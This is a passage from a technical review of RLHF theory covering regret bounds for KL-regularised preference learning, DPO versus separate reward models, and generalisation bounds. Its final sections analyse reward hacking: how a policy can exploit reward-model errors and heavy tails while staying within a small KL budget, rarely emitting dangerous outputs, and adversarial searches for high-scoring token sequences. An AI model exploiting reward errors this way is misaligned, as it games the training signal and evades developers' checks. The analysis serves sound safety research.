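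In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from π_ref, obtains a preference between them, refits the reward by maximum likelihood and updates the policy. Its *regret* is the total shortfall of the policies used over T rounds. The squared reward error after t rounds is of order 1/t, so the shortfall in each round is too, and the sum over T rounds is about log T. Without the KL penalty, the standard worst-case regret grows as √T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32. The regret counts only the responses from the current policy, so the quality of those drawn from π_ref doesn't affect it.

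Wu and colleagues state a bound of order e^η × d × log(NT). The factor d is now the *eluder dimension* of the reward class, which measures how long reward functions that agree on past data can keep disagreeing about new cases. This dimension can be very large for flexible models.

A successor from September 2026 removes it. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a regret of order

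η e^(2η) × log T × log(NT/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, both for scores and for Bradley–Terry comparisons. The proof is short. Any two policies that are optimal for rewards between 0 and 1 give a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). Every policy used so far therefore covers the responses of the current one, up to that factor. Standard theory bounds the total squared error over the t − 1 earlier rounds by a constant times log(NT/δ). The average error per round is thus of order log(NT/δ)/(t − 1), and the error under the current policy is at most e^(2η) times larger. Multiplying by η and adding up the rounds gives the bound.

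The exponential factor is harmless under a strong penalty and overwhelming under a weak one.

| β | η | Guaranteed probability of a response with reference probability 0.1 | e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.7% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | 55 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.07% | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0005% | 485 million |

At η = 10, the theorem's bound on regret over a million rounds is more than 10 billion, even without the constants and the last logarithm. Regret over that many rounds can't exceed about two million, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

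Optimistic methods avoid the exponential dependence on η. With score feedback, their regret bound is of order η × d × log(NT/δ), so the greedy bound is better only when e^(2η) log T is below the eluder dimension d. With 4,096 linear features, d is roughly 4,096 log T, so the bounds cross at an η of about 4.2, or β = 0.24. Both are upper bounds, and greedy sampling may do better than its bound. In a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and score feedback, Wang and colleagues found that greedy sampling had lower regret than the optimistic method for small and moderate η, but higher regret when η was large. Wu and colleagues simulated comparisons among six responses at η = 1 and found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic method, though regret grew similarly under both.

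Both papers also cover preferences that no reward function can represent, with the regularised Nash policy as the target. Wu and colleagues gave the first logarithmic regret bound for this case. Wang and colleagues obtain a bound without the eluder dimension, with e^(3η) in place of e^(2η). In a bound that keeps the eluder dimension, they reduce the factor that depends on η from ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η) to ηe^η, or from about 8,100 to 2.7 at η = 1.

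Greedy estimation also works with a fixed set of comparisons, but its bound grows exponentially with η. Wu and colleagues prove that 6η e^(2η+1) log(N/δ)/ε comparisons are enough under the Bradley–Terry model if both responses come from π_ref. For ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying the logarithm is about 12,000 at η = 1 and 8 trillion at η = 10. Some of this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because C can be as large as e^η, but the pessimistic method's bound is far smaller when coverage is good.

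### Sharp rates for finite sets of responses

Two papers work out almost exactly how much data is needed when feedback comes as scores and each response has its own reward, unrelated to the others. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed data from π_ref. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an optimistic method that learns online, for a single prompt. In the table, M is the number of prompt–response pairs, and the entries leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

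| | Strong penalty | Weak penalty | Where the two meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data: shortfall after n scores | ηMC/n | √(MC/n) | η² = n/(MC) |
| Online: total shortfall after T scores | between ηM log T and ηM log² T | √(MT) | η² = T/M |

In both settings, no method can do substantially better. The weak-penalty rates are the familiar ones for learning without a penalty. For a developer with fixed data, the rate changes from slow to fast when the shortfall is about β.

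In the three-response example at η = 10, M is 3 and MC is about 29. The fast rate begins after roughly 2,900 scores, and reducing the shortfall to 0.01 takes roughly 29,000. If a developer had 10,000 such prompts and learned nothing about one from another, reaching that shortfall would take roughly 290 million scores. Preference training is practical only because a reward model generalises between prompts, which these theorems don't account for.

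C measures how rare the good responses are, but M also matters because the learner may need to be accurate about many responses even when good ones are common. Under a strong penalty, π* gives every response some probability, so an error about any of them counts. Under a weak penalty, the difficult cases have many equally good responses. A method that maximises reward alone can settle on any one of them, but π* keeps all of them in their reference proportions. For example, if a third of the responses are equally good and π_ref is uniform, C is only 3 however many responses there are, but the learner still has to rule out the other two-thirds.

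These rates don't translate directly into sample sizes. With three responses per prompt, the lower bound for fixed data and a weak penalty holds only for n between 10MC log 3 and η²MC/(3,456 log 3). That range is empty unless η is above about 204 (β below 0.005).

### From the penalised objective to the best reward

The fast rate applies to the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective, which subtracts a penalty for diverging from π_ref. A developer may care more about how close the policy's reward comes to the highest possible reward.

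Let C now be the coverage number of the policy that always gives the best response, so π_ref gives that response a probability of at least 1/C. That policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most log C, and its value on the objective is at least the best reward minus (log C)/η. The optimum π* scores at least as high. If the learned policy is within ε/2 of π* on the objective, then

expected reward ≥ best reward − (log C)/η − ε/2.

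(The policy's own penalty can only lower its objective value, so its expected reward is at least as large as that value.) To bring the total loss down to ε, the developer can set η = 2 log C / ε. Putting this into the fast rate, with ε/2 as the target, gives

ηC/(ε/2) = 4C log C / ε².

The number of observations needed again grows as 1/ε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, η has to be about 460 (β = 0.002), and the formula gives 920,000 observations, compared with 10,000 for a 0.01-optimal policy at η = 10. Using the weak-penalty rate would remove the log C factor but leave 1/ε².

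Some problems require a large η, so a more careful argument can't avoid it in general. Suppose a prompt has two responses, π_ref gives the better one with probability 1/C, and its reward is higher by 2ε. To lose at most ε in expected reward, π* must choose the better response at least half the time, which requires η ≥ log(C − 1)/(2ε). For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, η must be at least about 110.

When reward gaps are large, π* can come close to the best expected reward. In the three-response example, its expected reward at η = 10 is 0.99, which is 0.01 below the best. But learning without a penalty would also be quick there, because a few observations are enough to order well-separated responses.

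The online results convert in the same way. Over T rounds, the penalty can reduce total reward by up to T log C / η, while the regularised regret is about ηM log² T. Choosing η to balance these two terms makes their sum grow as √T again, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues therefore warn that logarithmic regret on the regularised objective does not necessarily mean optimal regret in the ordinary sense.

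Whether this objection is serious depends on what the penalty is for. If it stands in for preferences that nobody collected, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, the regularised objective is closer to the real aim than the reward alone. If a developer uses the penalty only to stabilise training, the fast rate applies to an objective that isn't the developer's real aim.

### Prompts, rollouts and labels

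The theorems so far assume that a developer can calculate the optimal policy for an estimated reward on every prompt. Actual training uses a limited set of prompts and a few sampled responses (*rollouts*) to each. Two analyses from 2026 cover how well the resulting policy generalises to new prompts.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the true reward of any response is available as a score and is linear in known features. They split the shortfall on new prompts into three parts:

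- concentration error, because the best achievable value on the training prompts differs from the value on all prompts;
- optimisation error, because training stops before reaching the best policy for the training prompts;
- generalisation error, because the trained policy does better on those prompts than on others.

The bound on the last part uses *algorithmic stability*, which means that replacing one training prompt barely changes the policy's value on any prompt. With n prompts, the best policy for the training set has a shortfall of order 1/√n. Training for t steps adds a term of order t^(−1/4) for gradient ascent and t^(−1/8) for stochastic gradient ascent. Halving the term for stochastic gradient ascent would take 256 times as many steps.

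With enough prompts, the training set provably identifies the true reward weights exactly. This is possible because the true weights give the best policy for each prompt separately, so prompts never require conflicting weights. With 4,096 features, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the proof requires at least 200 trillion prompts. The paper treats such full coverage as unrealistic, and its 1/√n result relies on a weaker condition, that the training prompts gradually come to span the features that matter.

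*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) covers two complications that Li and colleagues leave out. The reward comes from a model trained on preference data, and the developer estimates the KL penalty from rollouts. Many implementations also clip each sampled value of log(π/π_ref) to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses don't destabilise training. The analysis bounds the gap between the objective the developer measures and the true one, but it doesn't bound how far the policy is from optimal.

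With n prompts and k rollouts per prompt, the error from sampling is at most

(1 + 2βτ) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nk))]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here are some values for β = 0.1, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Bound on sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.060 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | unlimited | 0.044 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 0.044 |

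Extra rollouts can't make up for too few prompts. If new prompts are easy to get, the bound implies it is better to spread a fixed number of rollouts over as many prompts as possible. These figures apply to a policy chosen before the developer draws the prompts. For a policy trained on those prompts, Tang and colleagues use a method that also accounts for how strongly the data shaped the policy.

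The bound shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n because it concerns how accurately the objective is measured, and any error in that measurement counts in full. A small error in the reward reduces the policy's quality only in proportion to the square of the error. It can therefore take more data to confirm that a policy is good than to find a good one.

Reward shift contributes a second error, which neither prompts nor rollouts reduce. It is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by

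√(average of ratio² over that distribution),

where the ratio compares how often a prompt and response occur under the new policy with how often they occur in the reward model's data. In the three-response example at η = 10, the multiplier is 3.1, so a reward error of 0.05 can become 0.155. That is more than twice the sampling error with 10,000 prompts and four rollouts each. A change in the mix of prompts multiplies it further. If coding questions make up 10% of the preference data but 40% of actual use, the extra factor is 1.4.

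When this term dominates, the developer should spend the budget on preference labels, preferably for prompts like those the new policy will face and responses like those it will produce. It is harder to tell when the term dominates, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward for each prompt, which affects both the reward model's squared error and the measured value of the objective.

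The third error comes from clipping and equals β times the average amount that clipping changes the log-ratio. Raising the clipping threshold τ reduces this error but increases the sampling error through the factor 1 + 2βτ. More prompts reduce only the sampling error, so a developer with many prompts can use a higher threshold to reduce the clipping error.

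## Choosing between a separate reward model and direct policy fitting

Most of the results so far assume that the developer trains a reward model and then a policy. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two stages by rearranging the formula for the KL-optimal policy to give the reward for which a given policy is best.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

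r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But it has the same value for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so it cancels:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ( β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] ).

DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and looks for the policy under which the observed choices are most probable. It minimises

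−Σ log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

The loss for direct policy fitting is the ordinary reward-model loss with r replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the policy's *implicit reward*. Computing it requires only the probabilities that π and π_ref assign to the recorded responses, so training needs no sampling.

In the running example at β = 1, the KL-optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.343, 0.379 and 0.279. Their implicit rewards are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77. These are the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each reduced by log Z = 0.77. The differences between rewards are unchanged, so the implicit rewards predict the right preferences.

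### When both methods have the same optimum

For a given β and reference policy, rewards and policies correspond one to one, up to a constant added to the reward for each prompt. If the reward model and the policy can both take any form, fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it therefore has the same optimum as fitting the policy directly to the same data. This holds even if the sample is small or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

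In practice, reward models and policies come from restricted classes, but the equivalence still holds if both are restricted in the same way. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a reward class that contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class. The reward stage then returns β log(π̂/π_ref) plus a constant, where π̂ is DPO's policy. For that reward, the KL-regularised objective equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π̂). Since π̂ maximises it, the second stage returns the same policy as DPO.

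*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds even when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward and the policy class doesn't contain the KL-optimal policy. It also proves that when both classes do contain them and data are unlimited, the two methods reach the same result even if the classes differ.

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF holds even when the KL-optimal policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than its rival, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues otherwise. In the running example, annotators prefer A, but at β = 1 the KL-optimal policy produces B more often. DPO still recovers exactly that policy from unlimited data, because its implicit rewards have the right differences.

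Yang and colleagues are right that the optimum shared by both methods can favour the worse response, as it does here whenever β is above 0.91. Their remedy changes the target by adding a constraint that the preferred response must be more probable. That constraint may not always be sensible, because a good 300-word answer is usually far less probable, as an exact string, than a poor ten-word answer.

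### What a correct DPO ranking means

A DPO ranking counts as correct if the preferred response gains probability relative to the other, even if both become rarer or the preferred response remains the less likely of the two. Wills and colleagues call the share of pairs ranked correctly *contextual preference accuracy*. The following example uses β = 1.

| | Reference policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
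| Preferred response | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rejected response | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| All other responses | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The probability of the preferred response has halved and that of the rejected one has fallen by 85%, so the implicit reward gap is log(0.50/0.15), or 1.20. This gap implies a 77% chance that the preferred response wins, and the loss on this record falls from 0.69 to 0.26. But the preferred response is still only a third as likely as the rejected one, and most of the probability the two lost has gone to responses that no annotator compared with either.

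A policy with probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 would have the same loss, because the comparison constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities and not the rest of the distribution. Two-stage training has the same gap in its data, but the reward model gives every other response some score, and the KL penalty applies to everything the policy produces. A developer using DPO should therefore evaluate responses sampled from the trained policy rather than rely on its ranking accuracy.

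### When one of the models is too small

Shi and colleagues work out what happens with unlimited data and perfect optimisation when the reward class excludes the true reward, the policy class excludes the optimal policy, or both. They measure success by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward. In the table, *online DPO* means DPO that keeps collecting preferences on new responses from the current policy.

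| Reward class contains the true reward? | Policy class contains the KL-optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the KL-optimal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class; DPO never does better and sometimes does worse, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the KL-optimal policy; two-stage training sometimes falls short |
| No | No, and the classes match | The methods tie; online DPO can beat both |
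| No | No, and one class is richer | Either method can win |

DPO can do worse than a separate reward model when the policy class is too small, because it picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the choices, which need not be the policy with the highest objective value. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the policy DPO picks depends on how often each pair appears in the data, just as a misspecified reward model does. In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces all three equally often. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for A, e^θ for B and 1 for C, so it can raise A relative to C only by lowering B relative to C.

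If nearly all comparisons are between B and C, DPO sets θ to about 1/β. This matches B's win rate of 73.1% but lowers A's probability. The table gives the results at β = 1 with unlimited data.

| Training | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, every pair equally common | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
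| Two-stage, accurate reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes the best response the rarest and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. Two-stage training with an accurate reward can't make the policy worse, because keeping the reference policy unchanged incurs no penalty. The reference policy produces each of the three responses a third of the time, so poor coverage doesn't explain DPO's failure.

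Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to each response's implicit reward. It allows only corrections that would leave the two-stage optimum unchanged, and they prove that for large β it recovers that optimum up to a small error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a restricted policy class caused DPO's lower accuracy, because the corrections could also help by absorbing noise in individual labels.

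### Why the policy is harder to learn than the reward

Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. A small reward model can be adequate because it only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token based on the response it is likely to lead to.

Suppose responses have two tokens and only the second affects the reward, which is 1 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one. The reference policy starts with token A or token B equally often, and it reaches a good ending 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. At β = 1, the KL-optimal policy starts with A 68% of the time. The reward model can ignore the first token, but the policy has to learn how the first token affects the chance of a good ending.

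Shi and colleagues show how this affects the number of comparisons needed. In their two-token task, the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. If a reward model is fitted with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, its average squared error on reward differences after n comparisons is at most of order √(k log d / n). The policy's scores for the first token also depend on what comes next, which spreads their weights over all d features, so the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n.

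With d = 4,096, k = 10 and constants left out, these bounds at 10,000 comparisons are 0.09 for the separate reward model and 0.41 for direct policy fitting. They cross at about 200,000 comparisons, after which the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the separate reward model. The corresponding bounds on the quality of the final policy cross at about 15,000 comparisons, if we also ignore factors that depend on the data. The theory therefore supports a separate reward model mainly when comparisons are scarce and the reward is simple.

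Their experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, two-stage training with the true reward beat online DPO. When they trained the full policy but froze most of the reward model, online DPO did better. In another test, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward by a margin that grew as the number of comparisons fell. These results agree with the theorems, but the experiments were small.

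### Training on a fixed set of responses

DPO never samples from the policy it trains, so it can't measure the KL divergence or detect probability shifting to responses outside the data. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues (2024) that offline methods like DPO therefore need broader data coverage than online methods. An offline method's data must cover every response the policy might learn to produce.

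Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, ask how much the choice of loss function matters. They assume that some policy in the class fits the preferences exactly, and they take it as the target. If the learned policy's expected loss is within a small ε of the target's, the KL divergence of the target from the learned policy is at most of order

√(Cε/c).

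Here C limits how much larger the squared error in log-probabilities can be on the target's responses than on the data, and c measures the curvature of the loss. For the logistic loss, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the policy predicts a near-certain win. The squared loss (implicit reward gap − 1)² has the same curvature everywhere.

To test this, they trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise text and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting model. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it peaked at a similar point and stayed there. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell under either loss, but much more sharply under the logistic loss.

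By the end of training with the logistic loss, the log of the ratio between the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities had moved by an average of 73 from its reference value, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10³¹ in the ratio. The curvature of the logistic loss had fallen to 0.00066, while that of the squared loss is always 2.

These results are consistent with the curvature theory, but they also have a simpler explanation. When annotators have judged a pair only once, the logistic loss has no finite best fit, whereas the squared loss penalises any gap above 1.

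The squared loss is also not tied to the Bradley–Terry model. For a win probability p, it is lowest at a gap of 2p − 1. In the running example, the best gaps are 0.46 between A and B, 0.46 between B and C, and 0.76 between A and C. The first two add up to 0.92 rather than 0.76, so no policy can match all three. The theorem's main assumption therefore fails here, even though ordinary DPO would have an exact solution.

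### Fitting a policy when the link is unknown

DPO relies on the logistic link to convert win rates into reward gaps. Kallus tested DPO on preferences from a different link, an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted by s in opposite directions. At s = 1.5, a gap of 1 on that link's own scale gives a win rate of 56%, and a gap of 2 gives 94%. If these win rates are converted to log-odds, the second gap would appear about 11 times as large as the first, instead of twice as large.

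Kallus's method starts from the same rearranged formula as DPO. Let h = log(π*/π_ref), and let t be the difference in h between the two responses. The reward difference is then βt. If the true link is some unknown increasing function F, then

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = F(βt) = G(t), where G(u) = F(βu).

The prompt and responses matter only through the single number t, so statisticians call this a *single-index model*. Because G is unknown, the data cannot separate β from it. The data can therefore determine h only up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt, and the developer sets the scale by choosing a KL limit instead of β.

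As shown earlier, three responses aren't enough to recover relative gaps when the link is unknown. Kallus proves that a rich enough set of comparisons can recover them, because gaps must add up along every chain of responses, and only a rescaling of t preserves all those sums.

Kallus gives three ways to fit the policy:

- Alternate between updating the policy and fitting the increasing function that best predicts the choices from t. Kallus proves that this converges to the right policy but gives no rate.
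- Estimate G by regressing the choices on t and use the estimate in the likelihood. An error in G then affects the policy only through second-order terms. For policy classes of limited complexity, the error in the policy shrinks as √(log n / n).
- Compare records with one another, and choose the policy whose values of t best separate wins from losses. This avoids estimating G but can be much slower. For one richer kind of policy class, the error shrinks as n^(−1/12), compared with n^(−1/4) for the regression method. Halving it would take 4,096 times as much data instead of 16 times.

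The guarantees assume that the policy class contains the target and that every response the reference policy can produce has at least some fixed minimum probability. For long texts that minimum is so small that the constants may be useless.

In a simulation with ten responses and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well under the logistic link. As the link moved further from logistic, DPO got worse and the regression method did best. DPO followed the same pattern in a small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the most stable alternative was a smoothed version of the third method. The smoothed version's loss adds the implicit reward gaps of two records before applying the logistic function. This version requires little change to existing DPO code, but Kallus's theorem for the third method doesn't cover it.

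### Why two stages can win with the same data

A reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none. Yet in many comparisons, online training with a reward model beats offline DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al.) investigates why, using Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same model and used the same human comparisons and the same DPO loss. For the online version, a separate reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the highest and lowest formed a new training pair. The table gives the paper's win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o.

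| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Swamy and colleagues argue that a separate reward model helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, so the reward stage finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons. The second stage searches only policies that are optimal for such a reward. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would reach the same result if it were restricted to the smaller set, but they know of no practical way to restrict it without first learning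 a reward.

A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. On held-out comparisons, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward.

They also tried to remove the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. When summaries were limited to two words, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary that was hidden from the models. A reward model would need information about the hidden summaries to predict this score well, so judging became as hard as writing. Online training gave no improvement in this setting.

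Neither test is decisive. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the data cover them better, and an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was unlikely to be accurate, and training on an inaccurate reward should fail under almost any theory.

The evidence against the rival explanations varies in strength.

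- *Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.* The reward model labels them using only what it learned from the original comparisons, so they add no information about preferences.
- *Offline training fails to stay near the reference policy.* Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. However, others found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap.
- *Extra samples make optimisation easier.* Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rate by only about half a point.
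- *Reward models make better use of varied data.* The advantage persisted when every comparison came from the starting model, with 56.8% for offline DPO and 65.2% after a further online round.
- *Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.* The experiments agree, but this leaves open why they should, given the same data and starting model. The difference in difficulty would account for it.

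The online round that starts from the DPO policy may also gain from resetting the reference policy, which weakens the original penalty. That can't explain the whole advantage of online training, because online training from the starting model kept the original reference and still beat offline DPO. The round from the DPO policy also improved a combined measure of fit to the human comparisons and closeness to the original reference.

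### What speaks for each method

Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and which assumptions fail. DPO is attractive when computing power is limited, because it avoids both a separate reward model and repeated sampling. It is also better when the only feasible reward model would be too weak to capture what annotators care about. It is safest when responses are short and those in the preference data resemble the ones the policy will produce.

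A separate reward model makes more sense when comparisons are scarce, good responses are much easier to recognise than to write, or the policy has limited capacity to change. It can also score new responses, so a developer who has prompts but no budget for more labels can keep training.

A developer who is unsure can fit both a separate reward model and DPO to the same comparisons and test them on held-out pairs, preferably with responses from the current policy. If the separate reward model predicts the choices clearly better than DPO's implicit reward, the extra training stage is probably worthwhile. Online DPO with that reward model is then a compromise that keeps DPO's simple loss but trains on the policy's own responses.

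## What the KL penalty guarantees when the learned reward is wrong

A separate reward model and DPO both tune the policy to a reward inferred from comparisons, and that reward contains errors. Write the learned reward as r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error. Relative to the reference policy, a trained policy then has

true gain = gain in learned reward − rise in average error.

Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the last term. How well this works depends on how much a policy can raise the average error while staying within a KL divergence of K from π_ref.

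### The most error a policy can exploit

No policy can score above β log Z on the KL-regularised objective, as the formula for the KL-optimal policy showed. Set β to 1 and use t(e − ē) as the reward, where ē is the average error under π_ref and t is any positive number. For every policy,

t × (rise in average error) − K ≤ log [average of exp(t(e − ē)) under π_ref].

Suppose the errors have Gaussian-like tails under the reference policy, which means that the right side is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Dividing by t bounds the rise by K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

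rise in average error ≤ σ√(2K).

With σ = 1 and K = 8 nats, the average error can rise by at most 4. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for rewards. This bound can't be improved in general, because if the error is exactly normal with standard deviation σ, the smallest KL divergence that raises its average by m is m²/(2σ²) nats, so a rise of 4 is possible at 8 nats.

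A developer who knows σ can turn this into a guarantee. If the learned reward has risen by 6 at 8 nats, the true reward has risen by at least 2. If the learned reward has risen by less than 4, the bound doesn't rule out a fall in the true reward. Eight nats is easy to reach. Picking the best of N responses gives a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 8.0 nats for N = 8,192.

If the tails fall off only exponentially, Mroueh's bound gains a term proportional to the KL budget K, so the exploitable error can grow almost in proportion to K when K is large.

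### Rare bad outputs

It would be a mistake to use the standard deviation of the errors in a sample as σ. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except about one response, which π_ref produces once in a million times and which the model scores 10 too high. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.01. But a policy that produces this response half the time has raised the average error by 5, and its KL divergence from π_ref is only

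½ log(0.5/0.000001) + ½ log(0.5/0.999999) = 6.2 nats.

The bound requires a σ of about 1.9 here, nearly 200 times the standard deviation, and a developer would need millions of samples to discover that.

| New probability of a one-in-a-million response | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

These are the lowest possible KL divergences, reached when all other responses keep their relative frequencies. A policy that gives dangerous instructions in one response out of a hundred, 10,000 times as often as before, can therefore have a KL divergence below 0.1. KL divergence is an average, so a rare change contributes little to it. The earlier limit on probability ratios, exp(R/β), is stricter when the reward range R is small and β is large, but it applies to the KL-optimal policy, not to every policy within a KL budget.

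### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound σ√(2K) fails when the error e has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The average of exp(te) is then infinite for every positive t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

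Their construction has two steps. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative frequencies. Then scale down all other responses to compensate. The favoured responses score at least t, so they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × log [(c/t) / P(learned reward > t)].

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL penalty shrinks to zero as the threshold t rises. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t), using c = 10 for both.

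| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average learned reward rises by about 15 in every heavy-tailed case and by about 10 in every exponential one. With the heavy tail, the policy can get this gain with almost no KL penalty by very rarely producing responses whose learned reward is vastly too high.

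The same policies gain almost no true reward if the true reward has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the KL divergence is close to zero. They also show that the construction applies to language models, because a model's tokens determine the finished text and the reward depends only on that text, so any distribution over responses corresponds to some policy.

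In the earlier formula, Z is infinite for every β, so the KL-regularised objective has no maximum, however large the penalty weight. Selecting responses by score has the same problem. If errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, the average true reward of responses scoring above t returns to the reference level as t grows, because extremely high scores are almost always due to large errors.

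These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training without a cap on KL would increase both the reward and the KL divergence, possibly with a real gain in quality. To find the policy in the table's second row, an algorithm would have to discover responses that π_ref produces once in a billion samples. A developer can also rule out the failure by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but clipping distorts the objective when real outcomes are themselves heavy-tailed. For example, clipped rewards would penalise a trading system no more for a very large loss than for a loss at the limit of the range.

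### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 7 billion parameters (Starling) and one with 1.4 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores of random tokens. Starling's scores of random tokens were ambiguous.

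Random samples reveal little about extremes, so the experiments also included a search for high-scoring token sequences, using a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.019, which is a very poor use of a KL budget. (The paper reports an increase of 0.026, which doesn't match its own figures.)

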